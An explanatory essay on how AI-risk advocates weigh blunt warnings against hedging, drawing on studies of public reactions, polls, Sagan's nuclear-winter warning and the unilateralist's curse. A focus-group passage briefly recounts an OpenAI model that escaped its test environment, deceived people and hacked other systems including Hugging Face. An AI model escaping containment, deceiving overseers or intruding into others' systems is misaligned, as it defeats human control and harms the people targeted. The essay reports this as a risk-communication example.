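The correction came from someone who knew both men and was willing to spend time on it. MacAskill hadn't yet confirmed his views anywhere Bensinger could see. The review had been viewed more than 100,000 times, and many people who read the exchange on X may never have seen the correction. The episode also hurt Bensinger, whose summaries Shlegeris was warning people about the following spring.

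People kept asking Yudkowsky in private what he thought effective altruism had got wrong, and he felt guilty about criticising Open Philanthropy without giving anyone there the chance to answer. So in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) stated the belief behind his criticism and asked people to refute it. He believed that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had expected human-level AI to be 30 or more years away and had put the chance of ruin below 10 per cent. He also believed that these views had determined where the money went. He said in advance that he would change his mind if shown that people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had real power over substantial grants or over what the organisation promoted, but that he wouldn't count discussion papers or friendly debates as evidence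 of this.

The philosopher Toby Ord soon produced evidence against the claim about Oxford, from an exercise he had run in 2017 with well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Each had privately drawn a curve showing when they expected human-level AI. The years by which they gave it a 50% chance were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median was 2034, only 17 years away at the time. MacAskill added that he himself had been wrong about timing, and that nobody should treat his views as Oxford's.

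On LessWrong, one commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* said that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety had been aimed at situations in which AI arrived sooner, or was more dangerous, than Yudkowsky's figures implied. Many staff thought they could help most in those situations. An engineer confirmed that the basic model for a report on how fast AI might take off, published two months after ChatGPT, was in place by December 2021. Yudkowsky answered that all the prize money in a contest for arguments against Open Philanthropy's views had gone to people who argued for later dates and lower risks.

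Matthew Barnett disputed whether the best-known forecast, Cotra's 2020 report, had been wrong. Its median date of around 2050 was for AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20 to 30 per cent a year, and Barnett still thought that date reasonable. Yudkowsky had treated the report as a forecast of human-level AI, which is an easier standard to meet.

Yudkowsky got much better information than he could have got by repeating his criticism in private. In his replies, though, he stood by his main view that Open Philanthropy's staff had been earnest but out of their depth, and he called them "funding bureaucrats". One respondent told him that such language made his descriptions less accurate. Owen Cotton-Barratt had noticed a similar problem in the invitation itself, where Yudkowsky asked for a fact check but described the beliefs in question as bad. Readers could tell him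 what people had believed in 2017, but that wouldn't settle whether the beliefs had been reasonable.

The discussion also revealed that Yudkowsky, one of the bluntest people in the field, had kept a small doubt about the scenario *AI 2027* to himself. When it appeared, he thought its title would hurt its authors' credibility if 2027 passed uneventfully, but he didn't say so because he expected it to make no difference. One of the authors replied that they had interviewed him for advice early in the project, hadn't been attached to the title, and would probably have changed it if he had complained.

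### What people hid, and what candour might have changed

Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy recommended AI governance grants, thought Yudkowsky misunderstood why others hedge. Since 2010, Muehlhauser's inside view had been that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. His all-things-considered view was more agnostic, because many thoughtful people disagreed and because it is hard to predict technologies that nobody understands yet. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how confident a person can reasonably be about such things, and less because of worries about what one can say in polite company.

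If many people reason as he does, their hedging is sincere. A commenter on Soares's post, who put the risk at around 25 per cent, gave another honest reason for hedging. The commenter wouldn't tell officials simply that the race should stop, because some ways of stopping it could make things worse. The commenter pointed out that Iranians who demanded an end to the Shah's rule hadn't known what would replace it, but also admitted to sometimes leaving out the plain statement "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this", and resolved to say it more often.

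Other people did hide what they thought. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers. They wanted to take seriously the possibility that powerful AI would come soon, but demanded confidentiality because they feared that if word got out, others would decide AI was worth getting into without also seeing that it was dangerous. The commenter thought this secrecy had shaped how Open Philanthropy's beliefs looked from outside. If so, Yudkowsky's mistaken picture of the funder may be an example of the harm, since even an expert with an interest in the subject couldn't tell what its advisers believed.

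There is much less evidence about whether candour would have done better. Habryka recalled that for about five years people working on AI governance had been the loudest in urging others to keep existential risk out of the media. After FTX collapsed, some people stopped listening to them. Public letters and articles about extinction followed in 2023, and he thought these had finally moved policy. He suspected this could have happened at least a year earlier, and perhaps in 2015, when Bill Gates and Elon Musk were already interested. But he also took seriously the possibility that it could not have worked before ChatGPT and GPT-4, because officials would have laughed. OliviaJ wasn't convinced that anyone could have spoken loudly before ChatGPT without the backlash people feared.

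Muehlhauser encouraged people who share Yudkowsky's view to argue for it loudly and often, because he thought a lack of political will was the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. But he credited most of the concrete progress so far to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. His examples of progress included government institutes that test AI, limits on exports of advanced chips, a draft European code of practice and the companies' own safety policies. But Leahy and Alfour saw the companies' policies as cover for continuing their work, and Bensinger later accused Anthropic of misleading the public by presenting its policy as binding. The work behind the scenes may also have depended on earlier, outspoken public work, since Muehlhauser noted that many of the people doing it had been influenced years before by writings about AI risk.

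A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether anyone could know enough to manage the Overton window. A speaker would have to predict how each audience will hear a statement, how journalists and opponents will change it, and how everyone else will respond to them. People think they can do this because they remember the few campaigns that worked and can explain any shift afterwards. Caution is also hard to prove wrong, because someone who is afraid to speak can always say that the time isn't right yet. The writer thought that years of careful phrasing about AI had moved the movement's public position away from its members' real beliefs, while ChatGPT changed public opinion. But the writer still believed that most of the effort to build credibility in those years had helped, and warned that Bensinger's account of this history also relied on hindsight.

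The post's main political example was "Defund the Police". According to the writer, activists in 2020 chose an extreme slogan so that modest reforms would look moderate beside it. Opponents then attached the slogan to every Democrat, including many who had never supported it, and the reforms suffered. One reader noted that a campaigner could have used the slogan sincerely, believing that policing was too unjust to keep funding. If so, the example also shows a risk of candour, because opponents can distort a sincere slogan as easily as a tactical one.

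If nobody can predict how the window will move, Soares can't be sure that courage will widen it either. The writer advised saying what you believe unless you have a good reason not to, partly because plain claims attract objections that show where you are wrong. The writer made an exception for cases with a well-defined audience, a short chain of causes, institutional backing and quick feedback. The people who drafted SB 1047 were closer to that exception than most, because they knew which legislators had to vote for the bill and who could veto it, and they learned the outcome. Someone who softens an essay today so that the public will accept a stronger one in three years has none of those advantages.

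## How do outsiders respond to blunt warnings of catastrophe?

In June 2023, weeks after hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about extinction, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's complaint that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. People who soften their warnings about AI usually worry instead that strangers will laugh at them or stop trusting them. Researchers have tested both concerns on people who don't work on AI.

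### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, all about AI as a threat to humanity, all about its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the topic would differ between groups.

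In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third). The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. People thought present harms were much more likely than extinction, whatever they had read.

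Participants answered straight after reading, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The critics were also worried about effects beyond individual readers' opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to research funding and regulators' attention. A reader can worry about two dangers at once, but a legislative committee with limited time may have to choose between them.

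### Frightening and milder versions

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student who posted the results as Johanna gave 1,200 Americans one of three articles about catastrophic risk from AI, or none. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The dangers-only article raised people's estimate of the risk most. Nine per cent of its readers called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2 per cent of the control group. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause in development.

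But readers found the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one, which partly offset the effect of fear. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator, the hopeful one slightly more than the others, though that difference could be due to chance. Johanna warned that the study had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone may explain the differences.

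Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found that the subject of an article affected readers' opinions of AI more than its wording did. They gave 718 Americans neutral articles about AI, some of which described the systems in human terms, such as "how they think", while others avoided such terms. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions. Another 97 people read three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. They came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make it safe. Their answers about whether humans might lose control of AI, the danger most people who warn of extinction have in mind, showed no clear change. The loss of confidence in testing might also be unwelcome to people campaigning for mandatory safety tests.

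Tone made little difference to AI experts in one survey. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly assigned experts a sober excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology in general, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None of the readings had a statistically significant effect on their beliefs. The experts found Russell's the most convincing, and one dismissed a reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each reading, so the survey could have detected only a large difference.

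In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 audience members said how likely they thought AI was to cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares (2026) compared their answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

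| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Didn't change it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but people had to choose from seven ranges, so the median could only move in large jumps. The mean rose by about six points. These people had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half the audience of about 180 didn't complete both surveys. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. Still, nobody who knew only a little lowered their estimate, which is evidence against the fear that newcomers will recoil from a blunt speaker. A second audience hearing a gentler talk would have shown whether bluntness helped.

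### Extinction, jobs or a real incident

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth of the six themes. The researchers concluded that campaigners should talk about everyday harms and use the resulting pressure to get rules that also cover the worst risks.

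This method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, "replacement" and "extinction" were the top reasons people gave for not developing it. People may consider extinction the best reason to stop AI but be more willing to sign a petition about their children.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives a reason why such tests may make the indirect approach look better than it is. He thinks people who argue from a worry they consider secondary tend to sound slightly off, and that listeners notice. Someone ranking sentences on a screen can't notice this, because there is no speaker. Soares also argues that rules designed for deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop anyone from building superintelligence, so a campaign for such rules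 could win a lot of support and still fail at what its organisers care about most.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI. The first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script described how an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, deceived people and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to both groups, and many participants were horrified. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are too small to give reliable percentages. But the result is similar to what the sceptical forecasters said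 in 2023, that they expected demonstrations of dangerous behaviour to move them more than theory.

Participants supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If the same is true of voters generally, a campaigner may not need to mention extinction to win support for those rules, though she would need to mention it for voters to know what she thinks about it.

### Do scientists lose trust by taking sides?

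An expert who believes AI may kill everyone will often want to say what governments should do about it. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether this kind of advocacy damages a climate scientist's credibility. They showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by an invented researcher. Depending on the version, he described a finding, explained the risks, called for action in general, called for limits on emissions from coal power stations, or called for more nuclear power stations. Readers found him noticeably less credible only when he called for nuclear power. No version affected their trust in climate scientists as a group.

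The experiment suggests that which policy an expert recommends matters more than whether they recommend one. That is some comfort to an expert who wants safety tests, which most people support, but less to one who wants a complete halt. Readers also saw only one post by a stranger, whereas someone who campaigns for years may become known as a partisan.

Endorsing a politician can reduce trust much more. *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 US presidential election. The following year, Floyd Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans and told some of them about the endorsement. Donald Trump's supporters who were told trusted the journal much less and were less willing to read its articles on Covid vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden's supporters hardly changed their opinion of the journal.

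### Ranges and vague hedges

Experts often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people stop listening. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw the figure alone, others with a numerical range, and others with a statement that it might be somewhat higher or lower. Both forms of uncertainty made people see the figure as less certain. Trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

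An expert could say that she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and that anything from 5 to 20 would be reasonable. If she instead says the risk is "hard to rule out", a listener may take her to mean one in a million or one in three. By giving the range, she admits doubt but still tells the listener roughly how worried she is.

In a 2019 study, Lauren Howe and colleagues gave 1,174 Americans scientists' predictions about rising seas. People trusted the scientists more when the prediction included a best and a worst case, but the gain disappeared when they also read that storms could make the damage worse in ways nobody could predict. A 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that people usually accept error margins but often react badly to news that experts disagree.

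The risk of extinction from AI is harder to talk about than unemployment. Statisticians can calculate the margin of error for an unemployment figure from their sample, but an expert's range for the probability of extinction reflects her own judgement. Experts also disagree openly, and their estimates often differ by much more than the range any one of them would give. An expert who leaves out this disagreement could seem more credible for a while, but listeners may feel misled if they later hear from experts who disagree with her.

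Sounding too certain also has a delayed downside. In a British experiment that Eleonore Batteux and colleagues published in 2022, 328 people read either a confident or a more cautious announcement about a Covid vaccine, followed by information that conflicted with it. The conflicting information did more damage among those who had read the confident version.

### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

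The best evidence comes from tornado warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms had recently been one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more. They interpreted this as a sign that people had stopped taking warnings seriously.

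Surveys of residents don't fit that explanation neatly. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and reported in 2019 that residents thought warnings were more accurate than they really were. People's estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter. People may not do what they tell a survey they would do when the siren sounds. The study of casualties measured what happened to people, but its explanation for why more of them died is an inference.

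Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect trust in a laboratory game where players decided each night whether to salt icy roads. Players trusted the advice less when it gave more false alarms, but slightly reducing false alarms didn't noticeably help. Players followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of frost.

Tornado forecasters can win back trust when a tornado arrives, but people who warn of extinction can't. A well-judged warning of an unlikely disaster will also usually look like a false alarm. If experts warn of five unrelated disasters, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening, there is a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that none will happen. People who were told "10 per cent" would then have no reason to feel deceived, but people who were told only "this could kill us all" may well think the experts were wrong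 five times.

A blunt warning is easier to dismiss later if it includes a date. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told an interviewer that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, objected less to this wording than to others repeating it without "could". If most people hear a prediction that humanity will die by 2030, they will count it as false in 2031, even if Coxon was right about the risk.

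### Carl Sagan and nuclear winter

In the early 1980s, the astronomer Carl Sagan and four other scientists calculated what smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war would do to the climate. In April 1983 they showed their results to about a hundred other scientists at a private meeting. On 30 October Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers to well over ten million homes. The technical paper appeared in *Science* almost eight weeks later, on 23 December.

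Sagan told *Parade*'s readers that after a major war the land could be dark and far below freezing for months, with temperatures of about −25°C. He added that even a small war might have a similar effect if it burned enough cities. The day after the article appeared, he and his colleagues opened a public conference in Washington. On 20 November, ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, to an audience of about 100 million, and Sagan discussed nuclear winter in the studio debate that followed. He had shown the work to experts first, but he told the public about an uncertain result plainly and before most scientists could check the details.

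Those details turned out to be too grim. The group's model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, whose heat would keep nearby land warmer. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a model with oceans and winds. Summer temperatures fell by about 10 to 15 degrees, compared with about 35 in the original, and the cold didn't last as long. People began to talk about a "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider thought human extinction was now extremely unlikely, but that failed harvests could still starve many people.

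Sagan made a worse mistake in January 1991. As war began in the Persian Gulf, he warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The sky over the Gulf went black at noon and temperatures there fell by several degrees, but little smoke reached the upper atmosphere and Asian harvests were safe. In *The Demon-Haunted World*, Sagan later listed the forecast among his errors.

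Historians have found it hard to measure what the warning about nuclear winter achieved. Lawrence Badash, who wrote a history of the subject in 2009, saw little sign that the warning changed American nuclear policy. Ronald Reagan mentioned the idea in an interview in 1985. But in a report to Congress that year, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible and argued that this supported what it was already doing, including research on missile defence. Mikhail Gorbachev, however, said in 2000 that models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He may have overstated their influence, since he had many other reasons to want fewer weapons and politicians tend to recall their motives in a flattering way.

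Sagan and his colleagues lost some trust among scientists because of the warning. In 1986 the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* that research on nuclear winter had become notorious for its "lack of scientific integrity". Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), describe colleagues who were annoyed that Sagan had gone to a magazine before the paper was out. They also describe physicists who supported missile defence and attacked the theory, and later attacked climate science. Those physicists might have opposed Sagan however he had published.

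Later research supports Sagan's main point more than the models of the late 1980s did. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that a war between the United States and Russia could cool the world by 7 or 8 degrees Celsius for several years. Other scientists still dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, so Sagan would have died without publishing if he had waited for them to agree. But he could have lost less credibility by giving *Parade*'s readers a wide range of temperatures and telling them what the model left out.

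### Scientists who understate

Cautious scientists can also mislead the public by understating a danger. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, including Oreskes, argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They compared past projections with what had happened and found that several were too low, including some for sea-level rise and Arctic ice loss. Scientists value restraint and expect colleagues to criticise an exaggeration more harshly than an understatement. Writing an official assessment that many people have to approve can strengthen this habit, for instance when scientists leave out a process they can't yet model, such as the faster movement of ice sheets.

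One objection is that this conclusion depends on which projections one picks. In 2012, Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Anny Cazenave found that sea level had risen by 3.2 millimetres a year instead of the projected 2, but that temperatures had risen about as much as projected. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that 111 of 114 model runs showed more warming from 1998 to 2012 than the main temperature record did. Warming sped up afterwards, so the end date matters too. Climate scientists seem to have understated some changes, but the evidence doesn't show that they understate change in general.

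Sagan was famous and wanted to prevent a war, while the official assessments had many authors who wanted to avoid criticism. Each erred in the direction one would expect from those motives. Anyone listening to a warning about AI might therefore ask what its author would lose by erring in each direction. A scientist who works for an AI company could be under pressure both ways, since her employer may want her to make its products sound both safe and powerful. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that talk of extinction can help sell the technology.

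### Does the fear of sounding alarmist still fit?

Most Americans now tell pollsters that they are worried about AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) and found more negative than positive views in each. It also cited a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

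Public First polled 2,064 Americans for *Politico* in mid-September, days after Coxon's resignation. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, so 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk. The timing may have raised the figures, but in an October 2025 YouGov survey, cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 per cent already thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

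American voters today are therefore unlikely to find it absurd when an expert mentions extinction. This may have been true earlier than many people in AI governance thought. In 2023, 59 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26 per cent disagreed, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Among those who disagreed, the most common objection, mentioned by 36 per cent, was that other problems mattered more. Officials may still have been quicker to laugh than voters, and surveys of voters can't rule that out.

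However, agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a 2025 survey of five countries in which people ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. In the YouGov survey, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Many people seem to believe that AI may destroy humanity without treating this as a reason to act. Repeating the warning won't change much for them, and an expert might do better to explain what could be done about the danger.

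Blunt speakers also have new critics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane and others in the industry blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Lehane has an obvious interest in quieter critics, and one attack is little evidence about how millions of other readers will act. But a speaker who reaches millions can't assume that everyone will respond peacefully.

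Voters agree less about remedies than about the danger. In the *Politico* poll, 48 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and 31 per cent opposed one. Support was 58 per cent on the left and 44 per cent on the right, although 17 per cent of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), published by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reports that voters prefer mandatory safeguards to either a ban or no rules. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning the development of superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea. If a ban becomes associated with one party, experts who call for it may lose the trust of the other party's voters, as *Nature* did when it endorsed Biden.

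## When is it better to wait, and how can a group hear doubts at less cost?

In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism for themselves and published it. According to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the staff thought secrecy fuelled the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a small elite, and that ending this secrecy was worth giving some help to other countries that wanted the bomb. But they could have argued against secrecy just as sincerely without publishing the mechanism.

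### Stating a worry without the details

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes several kinds. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, can help an attacker who lacks it. A general idea, such as the knowledge that splitting atoms can make a bomb, can be enough for a capable team. Even an idea that anyone can look up may become more dangerous when experts keep discussing it, because someone who wants to do harm has countless options and may learn from the discussion which are best.

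People can voice most doubts without revealing the dangerous details. Suppose a biologist thinks that a company selling DNA doesn't screen its customers properly. She can tell a conference that the screening wouldn't stop a determined buyer, and tell only the people who can fix it how to get past it. But most of her audience then can't verify her claim.

Keeping quiet can also do harm. Bostrom warned that able researchers may avoid a subject because it attracts cranks, which leaves important work undone. Clumsy attempts at secrecy can also draw attention to what they are meant to hide. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book about British intelligence, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. In 2010, Yudkowsky deleted a LessWrong user's disturbing thought experiment about a future AI. In the comments on *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective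 on AI alignment, one person thought hardly anyone would remember the post if Yudkowsky hadn't overreacted. Another thought the real mistake was inventing a supposed hazard and then publishing it.

Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* aims to clear up misconceptions about the term. Calling something an information hazard only identifies a risk. The label is not itself a reason for secrecy, though it is tempting to treat it as one. Bostrom did not try to weigh such risks against the benefits of publishing.

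### Did warnings about superintelligence attract investors?

It is hard to warn people about superintelligence without advertising it, because the danger comes from its power. During the argument on X in 2026, Scott Alexander accused MIRI of helping start the race to build superintelligence. He said MIRI had introduced DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to its funders, got Sam Altman and Elon Musk into AI, and built excitement in Silicon Valley. MIRI had also warned that the technology might destroy the world, but Alexander thought investors might have paid less attention to that part.

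Altman had similarly claimed, in a February 2023 tweet quoted by Smoking Robot (2023), that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded when few people took human-level AI seriously as a goal, and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

Bensinger called the story a myth that spreads because it is funny and because Altman is good at spreading stories that help him. He didn't think MIRI had sped up AI on balance, and thought any such effect was small. He said that avoiding saying anything that might speed up AI had been one of the most annoying constraints on his writing in his 13 years there. Neither man is impartial, since Bensinger was defending his employer and Altman was needling a critic.

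Investors also had other motives. According to *Book review*, a review of the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, Peter Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few others would. He had stopped investing by late 2012 because the company had become too expensive and mainstream for him. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, joined only in later rounds, and his fund ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

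In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. A commenter on *What just happened?* thought that drawing attention to powerful AI would inevitably make some people race towards it. Some wouldn't believe it was dangerous, and others would hope to win the race and then use their influence to make AI safe. A louder warning wouldn't stop the second group.

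A later post in the same series, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, puts more of the blame on what safety researchers did inside the companies. Some of them developed ways to train chatbots on human feedback, which the writer believes helped make ChatGPT usable and so brought many billions of dollars into AI. Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, has argued that the method wasn't very important to ChatGPT. The writer, who joined OpenAI in 2021, says the field tolerated such work partly because people were extremely afraid to criticise powerful figures in public. The writer had once voted down a critical post for fear of alienating OpenAI. If this account is right, some of the damage that Alexander attributed to speaking out happened because people kept their criticism to themselves.

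Talk about AI's power might also influence governments. West used to think it silly to worry about setting off an arms race, because defence leaders wouldn't listen to "random internet charity nerds". He began to reconsider after Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which other users linked to a congressional commission's support for racing China. One reader searched the commission's report and didn't find Aschenbrenner's name, though Aschenbrenner may still have influenced it. Another pointed out that most effective altruists working on AI safety believe arms races are bad, and that the commission had ignored this view.

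Early warnings about AI seem to have interested some people who went on to build AI companies, but there is much less evidence that AI would have arrived noticeably later without those warnings. The concern that warnings speed up AI also has little bearing on what people should say now. AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, according to *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, so investors don't need warnings from researchers to know that AI may be powerful.

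### When one person can decide for everyone

Suppose five researchers know of the same dangerous finding, and publishing it would be a mistake. All five want what is best for everyone, but each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent.

With 20 researchers it is 88 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the person who most overestimates the value of acting tends to decide for the group.

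Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies for the unilateralist's curse. The researchers could share their evidence and reasoning, although this may spread the dangerous information, and they may still disagree afterwards. Each could also allow for the curse without talking to anyone, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids low because the winner is usually whoever overestimated the most. Before publishing, a researcher would consider why the others, who know the same thing, have kept quiet. Or they could all "comply in action, defy in thought" by accepting a group decision, such as a majority vote, even if they privately disagree with it.

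A vote works very well when publishing is a mistake, but it can suppress a warning that the public needs. Suppose publishing is right, but each researcher has only a 30 per cent chance of favouring it.

| | Chance of publication if anyone can publish | Chance if three of the five must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing is a mistake, and each has a 10% chance of favouring it | 41% | 1% |
| Publishing is right, and each has a 30% chance of favouring it | 83% | 16% |

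Bostrom and colleagues raised this problem themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, but most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's Curse* argues that the vote could include outsiders, and that people may be more likely to remember the mavericks who were right than those who did harm. It also accepts that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

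*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that dissenters already face enough obstacles, including lawsuits, lost funding and loyalty to friends. It says anyone who advises silence should identify the specific harm they fear instead of citing a general rule. One commenter added that the officials around Daniel Ellsberg had taken part in what the Pentagon Papers exposed, so they weren't neutral judges of the common good. The same may be true of a company's staff when they vote on whether to reveal a fault in its product.

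The curse also applies when any one reviewer can block a sound warning. If each of five reviewers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that someone blocks it is again 41 per cent. An organisation that requires its lawyers, its publicity staff and three managers to approve every statement should expect to say too little.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) narrowed down where the curse matters. A chemist who sends a promising malaria drug on for testing despite a hint of side effects does little harm, because many later tests exist to catch them. Armstrong worried more about rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where nothing may catch the mistake, and he thought future AI fit all three categories.

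His distinction exempts most blurting. If a newcomer wrongly doubts a step in an argument, her colleagues can correct her, but nobody can take back the sequence of a lethal germ once it is published. Another commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* recommended that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", because a group's agreement is worth more when its members reached their opinions separately. Members can do so only if nobody pressures them to say what the others say.

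### The warning about mirror bacteria

Biologists have twice delayed dangerous work while they discussed it. In 1974 a group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on combining DNA from different organisms. The pause held until they met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines. Fifty years later, scientists publicly warned about an organism before anyone had made it.

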